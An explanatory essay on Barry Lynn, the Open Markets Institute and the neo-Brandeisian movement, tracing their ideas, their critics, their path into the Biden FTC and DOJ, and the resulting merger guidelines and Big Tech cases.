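# Barry Lynn, the Open Markets Institute and the neo-Brandeisian influence on technology antitrust

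## What do the neo-Brandeisians believe, and what did Barry Lynn add?

Barry C. Lynn is an American journalist who runs the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against monopoly. He and his allies want the government to use US antitrust law, which prohibits monopolisation, collusion and anticompetitive mergers, to limit concentrated private power as well as high prices. They are called neo-Brandeisians after Louis Brandeis, the Progressive Era lawyer and later Supreme Court justice who distrusted big business for political as much as economic reasons. Several of them held senior posts in competition policy under President Joe Biden, including Lina Khan, who began her career on Lynn's staff.

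### What antitrust law forbids

Three statutes make up most of US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolisation and agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing among competitors. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission Act, also of 1914, outlaws unfair methods of competition and created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department's Antitrust Division (DOJ).

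A company can legally hold a monopoly if it won its whole market with a better product. The Supreme Court held in 1911 that the Sherman Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints of trade, and in 2004 that monopoly power is unlawful only when accompanied by anticompetitive conduct, as the Cornell law professor Erik Hovenkamp recounts in *Economics or Populism?* (2026).

When a company loses an antitrust case, the judge has to choose a remedy. A conduct remedy sets rules for how the company behaves, such as requiring it to share data or give up exclusive contracts. A structural remedy splits the company or makes it sell a business. Neo-Brandeisians lean towards structural remedies, because somebody has to enforce a conduct rule for years while the company still has an incentive to evade it. Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, argued in June 2026 that renewed enforcement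 will matter only if courts order break-ups and divestitures.

### How consumer welfare took over

For much of the twentieth century officials used these statutes to limit concentration itself. Khan (2018), in *The Ideological Roots of America's Market Power Problem*, reads the legislative history as showing that Congress wanted to keep markets open, to stop large firms from extracting wealth from producers as well as consumers, and to guard against extreme private power. She quotes Senator Estes Kefauver, who sponsored a 1950 law that tightened merger control. He warned that people who lose the power to direct their economic welfare also lose the means to direct their political future, and that this would lead to fascism or nationalisation. In the 1960s the government won a suit to stop two Los Angeles grocery chains from merging into a firm with 7.5 percent of the local market. Luke Mullins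 (2019) uses the case in *Big Tech Is About to Spend a Ton of Money to Fight These People*, a magazine profile of Lynn and his team, to show how suspicious of size officials once were.

Robert Bork, a conservative law professor, did more than anyone to end this. In the 1960s he and Ward Bowman argued that rising concentration in an industry is evidence that bigger firms are more efficient there, so a law that stops concentration early also stops progress. In his 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*, Bork argued that the true goal of the statutes was economic efficiency, and that mergers, and even monopolies, were usually dangerous only when they harmed "consumer welfare". Judges adopted the phrase and in practice mostly asked whether prices would rise.

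The idea has an exact definition, which Erik Hovenkamp gives in a line:

consumer surplus = valuation − price

The valuation is the most a buyer would willingly pay. Somebody who values a glass of wine at $15 and pays $10 gets a surplus of $5. Consumer welfare is the sum of these surpluses over everyone in the market, and a business practice is anticompetitive if it lowers the sum. Better quality counts because it raises valuations, and innovation counts too. The formula doesn't assume that markets correct themselves or that enforcement backfires, so Hovenkamp is right that critics blame the standard for the opinions of the people applying it. But the sum leaves out anything that isn't a gain to a buyer, such as whether a shopkeeper keeps the shop or how much access a company has to senators. Hovenkamp regards this narrowness as deliberate and useful, while the neo-Brandeisians think it excludes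 much of what Congress was trying to do.

Scholars also dispute why Bork's side won. Khan describes an intellectual movement that rewrote the law's purpose. Herbert Hovenkamp and Fiona Scott Morton, in *Framing the Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis* (2020), agree that the movement (the Chicago School, after the university where it took shape) grew from a libertarian commitment, but they add that it had an easy target, because 1960s antitrust suffered from over-enforcement and from poor economics or none. *History and Turning the Antitrust Page* (2021) goes further and questions whether there was a "golden age" at all, since mid-century enforcement was uneven and large corporations had plenty of market power anyway. Either side can cite the Los Angeles grocery case, in which the government took concentration seriously at an early stage but went to the Supreme Court over a firm with less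 than a tenth of the city's grocery trade.

### From a Taiwanese earthquake to a theory of power

Lynn came to these ideas through supply chains. Mullins describes a working-class childhood in Miami with a father who hated his insurance job, got fired and was happier running a roofing business with a neighbour. Lynn went to Columbia, worked for newspapers in Latin America and became editor of a magazine called *Global Business*. In 1999 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in Taiwan killed nearly 2,500 people. Computer plants in Texas and California then shut down because the semiconductors they needed came from a single industrial town on Taiwan's west coast. Lynn wanted to know how a whole industry had come to depend on one place.

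Lynn's first book, *End of the Line* (2005), argued that manufacturers had handed production to outside suppliers, let the number of suppliers for a given part dwindle, and cut the spare stock that used to absorb a shock. He then turned to the buyers at the top of the supply chain. In *Harper's* in 2006 he made the case for breaking up Walmart, which he called a monopsonist, meaning a buyer so large that its suppliers cannot refuse its terms. He wrote that such firms were "slowly freezing our economy into an ever more rigid crystal". *Cornered* (2010) extended the argument from supply chains to the whole American economy, and *Liberty from All Masters* (2020) developed it into a theory of politics.

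The claim about fragility is the most original part. If only one company makes a component, a fire, flood or bankruptcy there stops production at every company that needs it. Khan's 2018 article lists fragile supply chains among the harms of monopoly and cites *Cornered* for the list. The earthquake is an imperfect example because chip production was concentrated in one place, and ten rival chipmakers in the same town would also have stopped. Antitrust law can change who owns the factories but has no direct way to move them. Lynn's argument works better where a dominant buyer squeezes suppliers until only one survives, or where a merger shuts a spare plant.

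He also holds that a dominant company governs people. A merchant who can reach customers only through Amazon lives under Amazon's rules about fees, ranking and returns, with no vote and often no practical appeal. The Open Markets Institute's *Our response to the article, "The Antitrust Theory of Everything"* describes small businesses as "living in tenancy to Amazon". This complaint has little to do with price, since a merchant could earn a decent living and still be a tenant. It seems to reflect Lynn's memory of his father's roofing business. According to Mullins, Lynn thinks one of the worst effects of consolidation is that a laid-off insurance salesman like his father could now hardly hope to support a family by starting his own business.

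Lynn connects this argument to democracy. He argues that companies with that much private power will use it to influence the state, and that those that own the channels of communication can shape what citizens know. In a *Washington Monthly* essay that the Open Markets Institute summarised in *To Defeat Trumpism, Relearn America's Language & Levers of Power*, he wrote that Donald Trump's power rests on systems Democrats helped to create, among them "concentrated corporate control" and "corrupted communications platforms". His ally Zephyr Teachout (2026) argues more generally in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles* that people must apply the premises of democracy to the economy if they are to be free in the rest of life.

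Much of this comes from Brandeis and Kefauver, as Lynn acknowledges when he speaks of reviving a lost tradition. (Mullins quotes Brandeis as saying that Americans may have democracy or concentrated wealth but not both, but there is no evidence that he said it.) Lynn added the supply-chain argument, attention to suppliers and small producers at a time when antitrust lawyers talked mainly about consumers, and a habit of making the case through reported stories about the people harmed. Khan, rather than Lynn, supplied the legal doctrine.

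### Khan's case against Amazon

In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, Khan (2017) took on the hardest case for the neo-Brandeisians, a very large company that customers like and that keeps prices low. She wrote the article as a law student at Yale, where Bork had once taught, and its title alludes to his book *The Antitrust Paradox*.

Its main target is the law on predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out a rival. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group*, a plaintiff has had to prove both that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost and that the seller had a realistic prospect of recouping the losses later by charging more. Plaintiffs usually fail to prove the second point. The judges reasoned that courts should be slow to punish price cuts, because competition is supposed to produce them, and that predation rarely makes business sense,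 because the losses are certain while the later profits depend on no new competitor turning up.

Khan thinks that reasoning fails for platforms. In 2017 she described Amazon as earning meagre profits because it chose to price below cost and expand widely, while its investors rewarded it for growth. A company in that position can afford losses for years, which makes predation rational. It can also recover the money in places the court does not examine.

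Suppose a platform and a small online shop both pay $20 for a box of pet food. The shop charges $21. The platform charges $16, sells a million boxes a year and loses $4 million a year. After two years the shop closes, and the platform has lost $8 million. It could now charge $22 for four years and earn the money back, which a court would recognise as recoupment. Instead it raises the price only to $20 and adds $1 to the fee on the ten million orders a year that merchants selling other goods take through its site. Pet-food buyers end up paying less than the shop used to charge. A plaintiff can show a price below cost but no recoupment in pet food, and so loses, even though a competitor has closed and merchants with nowhere else to sell are paying an extra $10 million a year.

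One of Khan's examples in the article is Quidsi, the smaller company that owned Diapers.com, which Amazon undercut on nappies and then bought. Her second worry is about companies that sell in a marketplace they also run. Amazon competes with merchants who depend on its infrastructure, and it can study their sales data to decide what to sell against them. Examining prices and output will reveal little of this while it is happening.

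A mainstream answer is that the merchants in the invented example will pass some of that dollar on to their own customers, so a consumer-welfare analysis would eventually find the harm. On this view, the recoupment rule is too strict, but courts could fix it without giving up the consumer welfare standard. By 2018, other contributors to the *Yale Law Journal* were proposing similar fixes, and Khan replied that they "pick at the symptoms of an ideology". Her predatory-pricing argument does not obviously require giving up the standard. Her argument about merchants' dependence relies more on that step, because a platform can have power over a merchant without any shopper paying extra.

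Khan's article ends with two ways to deal with Amazon. The first is to restore older antitrust principles by treating below-cost pricing by a dominant platform as presumptively illegal and limiting the platform's freedom to enter or buy businesses that compete with the companies relying on it. The second is to accept that one platform may naturally dominate and, instead of breaking it up, make it a common carrier that must serve all comers on equal terms, as the law once did with railways. The article made Khan famous and intensified calls to break up Big Tech, a blunter approach than the one she had set out.

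### Does Lynn blame monopoly for everything?

In May 2026 the journalist Jonathan Chait published a critique of Lynn in The Atlantic, *The Antitrust Theory of Everything*. Chait calls Lynn the intellectual godfather of the school but accuses him of tracing nearly every American problem to a single cause, monopoly. He relies largely on Lynn's own words. In *Liberty from All Masters* Lynn wrote that monopoly causes "just about every ill in our society today", and elsewhere he has linked it to the rise of the radical right, a surge in racism and homophobia, and attacks on reproductive choice. Chait argues that people who attribute all problems to one cause reject every solution but one and come to treat anyone who disagrees as corrupt. Lynn told him that the only liberals who still disagree are "those who are paid to do so".

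The economics blogger Noah Smith, who had supported stronger antitrust for years, took up this criticism in *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*. He points out that blaming monopoly for racism requires believing that racism has risen recently, that economic causes explain the rise, and that corporate concentration is the main one. He doubts all three. He also objects to Lynn's claim, quoted by Chait, that most prices are "entirely arbitrary and political in nature". Fish prices, for example, rise when bad weather keeps boats in port, which is not a political cause.

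The institute answered Chait twice. Its first statement thanked him for the recognition, called its own approach common sense, and listed harms that people see around them, from medical bankruptcy to non-compete clauses, but did not address any of the quotations. A later post, *Barry Lynn Responds to The Atlantic*, was sharper. It said that Chait had "mischaracterized and misrepresented" much of the work and left out essential facts, and that the magazine had declined to print a letter of correction. Sandeep Vaheesan, the institute's legal director, offers a better defence in *Why Antitrust Reform Matters*. He contrasts antitrust reformers with Marxists and says the reformers set themselves "comparatively modest goals", using one set of legal tools. That describes Khan's article fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with Lynn's description of his creed as "an all-encompassing framework".

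Chait has Lynn's rhetoric about right, and that rhetoric is a poor guide to where antitrust would help. But each of the narrower claims could be true even if monopoly had nothing to do with homophobia. Chait's more damaging point is that Walmart was supposed to lock the economy in place, yet it lost market share to Amazon and others without government intervention. Lynn could reply that one giant gave way to another, but an economy locked in place should not have allowed even that.

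### Size or conduct?

Two law professors named Hovenkamp attacked the school's legal programme in 2026. Herbert Hovenkamp, of the University of Pennsylvania, did so in *Antitrust Populism*, published in his newsletter The Monopoly Problem. He starts with precedent. In 1911 the Supreme Court named high prices, restricted output and worse quality as the evils of monopoly. It has since repeated consumer-focused goals more than 70 times, and has said repeatedly that size alone is no offence. He then argues that aircraft makers are larger than French restaurants because scale makes aircraft cheaper and better, and that a law against bigness would sacrifice those benefits. It would hurt workers as well as shoppers, since lower output means fewer jobs. Hovenkamp also asks how anyone would measure "corporate power" or know when there was too much of it.

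Erik Hovenkamp adds that harm to competitors is a poor indicator of harm to competition, because price-fixing does not hurt the rivals who take part, while a good new shop hurts every other shop in town. He also disputes the political argument, saying the evidence does not show that market concentration is a major source of political influence. Breaking companies up would do little to reduce that influence anyway, he says, because firms have a constitutional right to lobby together, and five companies created from one could join a trade association. Herbert Hovenkamp notes that, according to the evidence, such associations are much stronger lobbyists than big companies and are often dominated by smaller firms.

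This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use antitrust to curb lobbying. It matters less for Lynn's worry about communications, because a company that decides what millions of people read has influence that counts of lobbying don't measure. The school has a partial answer to the measurement problem. Teachout has called for simple, publicly legible rules with little case-by-case economics, and regulators could ban mergers above a fixed market share without a theory of corporate power. Simple rules will block some mergers that would have lowered prices, while case-by-case economics will allow some that should have been blocked. How people weigh those mistakes depends a good deal on whether they think monopoly has been getting worse.

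### Has market power grown?

Economists thought in the 2010s that they had a fairly good answer. Smith lists the findings that persuaded him then: rising concentration, rising profits, weaker investment, lower wages where few employers compete, and above all rising markups. A markup is the price of a product divided by the cost of making one more unit. Company accounts do not report that cost, so the economists Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout, who found a large rise, inferred it:

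markup = output elasticity × (revenue ÷ spending on a variable input)

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1 percent more of the input. If revenue grows faster than spending on inputs while the technology stays the same, the firm must be raising its prices relative to its costs.

Markup estimates depend heavily on which costs count as variable inputs. A company that spends less on factory labour and more on software and marketing will seem to have raised its markup if the researcher counts only factory costs. Smith, drawing on a 2024 survey by Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, adds that companies make many products without reporting which costs belong to which, and that market boundaries shift over the years. Some economists attribute essentially the whole rise in markups to the finance sector. Smith also cites Alvarez and colleagues (2025), who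 found that markups held steady during the post-pandemic inflation, contrary to claims about corporate greed by politicians such as Elizabeth Warren.

Smith cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021), Rinz (2022) and Autor and colleagues (2023) for the finding that employer concentration in local markets has fallen in recent decades, even as national concentration rose. Both can happen at once. In another invented example, ten towns each have one hardware store of the same size. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results, so every town scores 10,000 (100²) and the country scores 1,000 (ten times 10²). A chain then opens in every town and takes half the trade. Each town's score falls to 5,000, while the country's rises to 2,750. Shoppers and shop workers have more choice, but a supplier that sells to hardware stores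 across the country now faces a buyer with half the market, which is the situation Lynn described at Walmart.

Smith thinks it is still an open question whether the earlier findings were right, and that the movement refuses to accept this. That seems fair on the evidence he assembles. This uncertainty weakens any claim that rising monopoly explains a generation of slow wage growth. It matters less in court, where a judge looks at one market at a time.

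Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *How to fight monopoly*, would rather look at barriers to entry, which keep new competitors out. His example is Hollywood, which is more concentrated than ever after Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026. Yet it was near the end of its healthiest year in a long time, with about $8.76 billion in domestic ticket sales by mid-November. The merger was six weeks old when he wrote, so the year's ticket sales provide almost no evidence of its effects.

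## How did Lynn's circle get from a think tank into government?

Lynn began campaigning before most of this research existed. In 2010 he started a small programme on monopoly at New America, the Washington think tank where he already worked. New America's staff profile *Lina Khan* gives the programme's original name as the Markets, Enterprise, and Resiliency Initiative, which fits his interest in supply chains. It later became Open Markets.

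### Magazine articles instead of white papers

Think tanks normally publish research papers for specialists, but Lynn and his colleague Phil Longman, also a journalist, wrote articles for the general public about people harmed by monopolies. Many appeared in the *Washington Monthly*, a small political magazine. Specialists weren't interested in their work anyway. Longman told Mullins that nobody paid attention "because we didn't have a PhD after our names".

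Lynn had no business donors for this work, so he raised grants from a few small foundations and supported himself partly by writing for American Airlines' in-flight magazine. Leading politicians refused his calls. He and Longman got meetings with Martin O'Malley of Maryland and with the staff of Jim Webb of Virginia, but neither politician would take up the issue. Lynn once interrupted a meeting between the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz and a student, promised to take a minute, and stayed for an hour, but Stiglitz seemed unmoved.

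The first sign of success came in 2012, when the economist Paul Krugman cited Lynn and Longman's work in his New York Times column. The more important convert was Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts senator who had made her name attacking Wall Street after the 2008 crash. In 2016 Warren had dinner in her Senate office with Lynn and Khan, according to the New Statesman (2025). Lynn also brought Jonathan Kanter, a lawyer in private practice, according to Prospect's *Could this idea save the Democrats?* (2026). That June Warren gave the main speech at an Open Markets conference and warned about corporate concentration across the economy.

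### The break with New America

The conference also started the quarrel that ended Lynn's time at New America. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given the think tank about $21 million over the years. The Intercept (2017) obtained the emails that Lynn and Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, exchanged after the conference. Slaughter asked why nobody had told Google about the event and said Lynn was endangering funding for others while she was trying to expand the relationship with Google. Lynn replied that he had told colleagues, that the event was public, and that his team did not normally warn companies about its work.

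In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a 150-word statement applauding the fine. Schmidt complained to Slaughter, the New York Times later reported, and the statement disappeared from New America's website for a while. On 29 June, within days of the fine, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave.

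Slaughter offered Lynn two months to turn the programme and its eight full-time employees into a separate organisation. Cohen (2018) reports in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* that she also wanted the two sides to agree on an explanation that disparaged neither. Lynn took the story to the New York Times instead. The paper published it on 30 August, and New America dismissed him the same day. The next day his team relaunched as the independent Open Markets Institute in a rented co-working space. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who had been a fellow of the programme, became chair of the board. She wrote in *How I Got Fired From a D.C. Think Tank* (The Intercept, 2017) that Google had proved Lynn's thesis better than words could.

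In *New America's Response to the New York Times* (2017), Slaughter called the implication that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". She wrote that Google had known the programme's views for years, and that the problem was Lynn's repeated refusal to meet the think tank's standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". The Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn't Prompt Critic's Ouster* reports that co-chair Jonathan Soros told staff neither Google nor Schmidt had threatened funding or asked for changes to the research. The board then hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America and reported that they did not generally see funder pressure as the cause of Lynn's departure.

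None of the published emails contains a demand from Google. The main evidence that Slaughter cited Google's reaction when she told Lynn to go is Lynn's own email, and she denied it in her reply. But the two explanations overlap, because the uncollegial behaviour consisted largely of giving colleagues too little notice, and one purpose of the notice was to let them warn donors. Slaughter told a staff meeting that "basic courtesy" required a heads-up to funders about bad news, though she later told Cohen that there had never been a rule about it. Even if Google asked for nothing, a think tank seeking more money from it had reason to worry about how it would react, and Lynn had long argued that powerful companies restrict what people say in this way.

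### What did Khan learn from Lynn?

Khan joined the programme in 2011, soon after graduating from Williams College, where she had edited the student newspaper. She knew nothing about antitrust. According to The New Yorker's *Lina Khan's Battle to Rein in Big Tech* (2021), Lynn wanted a researcher with no formal economics training who would see the subject fresh. He told the magazine that "she had no idea what this entailed or what she would become".

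Khan's first subject was book publishing. Amazon was selling e-books at a loss to draw customers to its Kindle reader, and eventually had more than 70 percent of the e-book market, enough to make publishers accept its terms. Khan's research helped Lynn write a *Harper's* article about it in 2012, five years before her own article on Amazon. She then spent four months reporting on chicken farming. Most of the farmers had to buy their chicks and feed from the processing company that bought the grown birds, and the company could set the price because it had no local competitors. In Columbia Law School's *Antitrust Scholar Lina Khan Joins Faculty*, Khan says talking to the farmers gave her "a much more visceral sense of the power dynamics" and influenced her decision to study law.

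Khan had other teachers besides Lynn. In *Mentoring the Leaders of Tomorrow*, a fundraising letter for the *Washington Monthly*, Longman (2024) recalls proposing their joint article on airline deregulation and editing her later pieces for the magazine. In 2014 Khan was policy director for Teachout's campaign for governor of New York. She then chose Yale Law School over a reporting job at the *Wall Street Journal*. Lynn had given her a subject and taught her how to investigate it, but he was not a lawyer.

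After Yale, Khan worked for Lynn again as the institute's legal director, spent part of 2018 as a legal fellow for FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, and took a fellowship at Columbia. In March 2019 she joined the staff of the House antitrust subcommittee, where she spent 16 months helping to lead its investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. By the time the 449-page report she helped write came out in October 2020, she had credentials that were largely independent of Lynn.

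### Stoller, Wu and Kanter

Matt Stoller discovered Lynn's work during the financial crisis. He was a young congressional aide, taking calls from people who were losing their homes while the government rescued the banks, and he found Lynn's *Cornered* while looking for an explanation. He was on the Open Markets team when it left New America in 2017 and was still a fellow at Open Markets in September 2019. His book *Goliath*, published that year, retells a century of American politics as a fight over monopoly, with a forgotten Texas congressman, Wright Patman, as its hero. Stoller later became research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that Lynn's former deputy Sarah Miller founded in 2020, and he writes BIG, a newsletter about monopoly. He is more of a campaigner than a theorist, and has probably done more than Lynn to bring the movement a popular readership.

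Tim Wu's career did not depend on Lynn, as he was already a well-known Columbia law professor who had coined the term "net neutrality" for the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. His documented connections to Lynn are mostly through other people. In 2014 he sought the nomination for lieutenant governor of New York while Teachout, then an Open Markets fellow, sought the nomination for governor. He got to know Khan during that campaign and later encouraged her to join the Columbia faculty.

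Wu's short book *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), named after a phrase of Brandeis's, made much the same historical argument about Congress's intent as Khan's article of that year. In October 2019 scholars in the movement wrote the Utah Statement, a brief manifesto that Wu published. It called for democratic checks on concentrated private power and for specific legal changes, such as overruling the *Brooke Group* test for predatory pricing and presuming that non-compete agreements are unlawful. It also said that antitrust cannot remedy every kind of economic distress, a qualification Lynn seldom makes.

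Kanter was also an ally with a career of his own. He had worked at the FTC and then represented companies with antitrust complaints against Big Tech, so his convictions matched his clients' interests. He told Prospect that around 2008 he grew disillusioned with antitrust lawyers' reliance on economic models, and that he began talking to Stoller, then to Lynn and Khan. At first, he said, "you could count them on two hands". The Federalist Society's *Jonathan Kanter* page lists a November 2017 panel on the consumer welfare standard that he shared with Lynn. He spoke at a conference of Lynn's institute the following June. In 2020 Kanter left the law firm Paul, Weiss because his cases against Big Tech conflicted with its work for Apple and others.

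### The 2021 appointments

Nobody in the group expected to run the agencies. Stoller assumed that under Biden "the old guard would still be running things" and that the reformers would at best get a hearing. Early rumours suggested he was right. Merrick Garland, the attorney general, reportedly wanted Susan Davies, a corporate lawyer who had worked for Facebook, to head the DOJ's Antitrust Division. Another leading candidate was Renata Hesse, a former Obama official who had worked for Google and advised Amazon on its purchase of Whole Foods.

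Left-leaning publications attacked these candidates for the clients they had represented. On 28 January 2021 the American Prospect, a progressive magazine, ran the headline "Merrick Garland Wants Former Facebook Lawyer to Top Antitrust Division". The objection was a little unfair to Hesse, who as acting head of the division in September 2016 had given a speech that The Nation admired for dismantling the Chicago School's reading of the law. Neither she nor Davies got the job. The hostile coverage made both choices politically riskier for Biden, but the public record doesn't show how much it affected his decision.

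Biden named Wu to a new White House post on competition policy on 5 March and nominated Khan to the FTC on 22 March. The Senate confirmed her 69 to 28 on 15 June, and Biden made her chair the same day, at 32. Stoller told The New Yorker that if anyone had suggested this a few months earlier, he would have asked, "Are you totally crazy?" (*Will Joe Biden and Lina Khan Cut the Tech Giants Down to Size?*). In July Biden chose Kanter for the Antitrust Division, and the Senate later confirmed him 68 to 29. Lynn said that Kanter's nomination, on top of the others, "spells the end of the era of unaccountable monopoly power in America" (Common Dreams, 2021).

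Lynn took no government post, but he told Hendrix in *From King James to Google* (October 2024) that his institute had been talking for years with people at the DOJ and FTC about who should own the data Google collects.

### Would it have happened without Lynn?

Other developments also helped Lynn's circle. The financial crash discredited the officials who had let banks grow so large, and it led both Stoller and Kanter to look for an alternative. Economists then made concern about consolidation respectable. In 2016 President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers published research on consolidation, and the Democrats put antitrust back in their platform. At a University of Chicago conference in March 2017, where Lynn, Khan, Kanter and Teachout all spoke, the Federal Reserve economist Justin Pierce presented evidence that manufacturing mergers were associated with markup increases of 15 to 50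 percent and no significant gain in productivity. Mainstream economists thus helped Lynn gain part of his audience, although he resented them.

Donald Trump's election in 2016 turned many Democrats against Silicon Valley. The New Statesman attributes this partly to a wish to blame Facebook for the defeat. In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, had improperly taken the personal data of more than 50 million Facebook users. Congressional staff began asking Lynn's institute for help, and Miller said it could not keep up with the requests. The institute briefed aides to Warren, Bernie Sanders and other presidential candidates. It also helped New York politicians fight Amazon's plan for a second headquarters in the city.

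Republicans had their own grievance against the platforms, which conservative broadcasters such as Tucker Carlson accused of censoring the right. That complaint has little to do with Lynn's theory, but it made his targets unpopular in both parties. The Senate was evenly split in 2021, so at least 19 Republicans must have voted to confirm Khan and at least 18 to confirm Kanter.

Lynn made much the same arguments from 2010 to 2015 and got almost nowhere, which suggests that events created most of the demand for them. But those events did not have to lead to antitrust. Cambridge Analytica was a scandal about personal data, and Congress could have responded with a privacy law. Lynn already had an explanation that blamed monopoly, and he had people who could turn it into speeches, articles and legal briefs. His influence is clearest with Warren, whom he met before both the election and the scandal.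 It is weakest in the choice of Wu, who would have been a plausible competition adviser to any Democratic president.

### Where they are in late 2026

Khan left the FTC after Trump returned to office in January 2025. She is an associate professor at Columbia and has run its new Center for Law and the Economy since April 2026. She co-chaired the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist who became mayor of New York City in January 2026. On 22 July his administration named her board chair of the city's Economic Development Corporation, as Singh (2026) reported in *New York City mayor taps ex-FTC Chair Khan for key economic post*.

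The corporation is a nonprofit that acts as the city's development agency. Its board must approve its projects and deals, which have included the Hudson Yards development and the city's ferries, according to Kim (2026), in *Mamdani to appoint antitrust crusader Lina Khan as chair*. Critics have long called the agency too close to business. Khan can scrutinise its deals, but the job of running it from day to day went to Anthony Shorris, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. Her position gives her no power to enforce antitrust law, and Tissera and Donaldson (2026), in *Lina Khan starts at the EDC today*, called it "pretty low-profile" when she started on 30 September.

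Kanter left the DOJ at the end of Biden's term and by March 2026 held professorships at Carnegie Mellon and Washington University, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call with Jonathan Kanter on The Ticketmaster–Live Nation Lawsuit* (2026). Wu had returned to Columbia in 2023. His latest book, *The Age of Extraction*, describes how technology platforms take wealth from the people and businesses that depend on them. Wu also argues that earlier antimonopoly policy laid the groundwork for the American technology boom, in answer to those who think breaking up big companies would end it.

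## How did the school change FTC and DOJ policy toward Big Tech?

Only Congress can change the antitrust statutes, and judges interpret them. But Khan, Kanter and Wu could rewrite the government's own policy and choose which companies to sue. They rewrote the policy within three years, but the courts have yet to break up a technology company.

### The 2021 executive order

On 9 July 2021 Biden signed Executive Order 14036, which Wu had helped to write. It contained 72 initiatives for more than a dozen agencies, covering matters from hearing aids to rail freight, and created a White House council to follow up on them. At the signing Biden said the country had taken a wrong turn forty years earlier by following Robert Bork. He also committed the government to fighting monopsony, the kind of buyer power that Lynn had criticized Walmart for using 15 years earlier.

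A president cannot give agencies powers that Congress has withheld, and Biden could only encourage the FTC, an independent agency, to act. Some of his order's initiatives still worked, such as the one that has let American shops sell hearing aids to adults without a prescription since 2022. The most ambitious was to limit non-compete agreements, which the Utah Statement had wanted the law to presume unlawful. The FTC adopted a rule against nearly all of them in April 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, ruling that the agency had exceeded its authority. Diana Moss, an economist at the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, argues in *Charting a Center-Left Course For Antitrust Enforcement* (2026) that the economic evidence supported only a narrower ban covering low-wage and unskilled workers. Trump revoked the order in August 2025, but this did not by itself undo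 rules that agencies had already made.

### The 2023 Merger Guidelines

Companies have to notify the FTC and DOJ of large mergers, and the two agencies publish guidelines on which ones they are likely to challenge. Judges don't have to follow the guidelines but often cite them. Khan and Kanter issued a new version in December 2023.

The main numerical test uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares explained in the hardware-store example. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed that a merger would increase market power if it raised the index by more than 200 points, to above 2,500. Khan and Kanter cut those figures to 100 and 1,800. They also added a presumption against any merger that leaves one company with more than 30 percent of a market and raises the index by more than 100. Companies can still rebut either presumption, for instance by showing that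 new competitors would soon enter the market.

In a hypothetical market where six companies have shares of 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 percent, the index is 1,850. If the two smallest companies merge, it rises by 200 to 2,050. In 2010 the agencies might have investigated that deal but would not have presumed it harmful, as they have since 2023. The 30 percent test also applies if a company with 29 percent buys one with 2 percent, because their combined share is 31 percent and the index rises by 116. The number of small competitors that remain makes no difference.

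These thresholds are less radical than they look. Ronald Reagan's Justice Department used 1,800 and 100 in 1982, and the 30 percent figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court case. The neo-Brandeisian influence is clearer in other provisions. The agencies now consider whether an industry is already consolidating, whether a company has made a string of small acquisitions, and whether a deal would entrench a dominant company. A provision on platforms covers the conflict of interest Khan had described at Amazon. Another covers mergers between buyers that would hurt workers or suppliers, an issue Lynn had pressed for years.

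The July 2023 draft went further. For example, it would have let the agencies presume harm when a merging company controlled more than half the supply of something its rivals needed. According to Moss, the agencies dropped several such presumptions after heavy criticism, and the final text has only a weaker version of this one, in a footnote.

Trump's appointees did not repeal the merger guidelines when they took over. In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the new FTC chair, told his staff that the guidelines remained in effect because businesses and courts need rules that don't change with every administration. This is probably the best evidence that the school's influence on policy outlasted its time in office. But both agencies resumed settling merger cases that Khan and Kanter would more likely have fought.

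### Seven technology cases

The first Trump administration began two of the seven main cases, against Google over search and against Meta. Khan and Kanter inherited them.

| Case | Filed | President | Theory | Outcome in court | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | DOJ and states, October 2020 | Trump | Paid for default placement to keep rivals out | Illegal monopoly, August 2024; break-up refused, September 2025 | Both sides appealing |
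| Meta | FTC, December 2020 | Trump | Bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors | Meta won, November 2025 | FTC appealed, January 2026 |
| Google ad tech | DOJ and states, January 2023 | Biden | Monopolised and tied tools for selling web ads | Illegal monopolies, April 2025; break-up refused, September 2026 | Draft final judgment unsigned on 6 October |
| Amazon | FTC and states, September 2023 | Biden | Punished sellers for lower prices elsewhere; tied Prime status to its delivery service | None yet | Awaiting trial |
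| Apple | DOJ and states, March 2024 | Biden | Restricted apps and devices to keep users on iPhones | Judge refused to dismiss, June 2025 | Awaiting trial |
| Meta–Within | FTC, July 2022 | Biden | Removed a potential competitor in virtual-reality fitness | FTC lost, early 2023 | Closed; deal completed |
| Microsoft–Activision | FTC, December 2022 | Biden | Could withhold games from rivals | FTC lost, July 2023 | Closed; deal completed |

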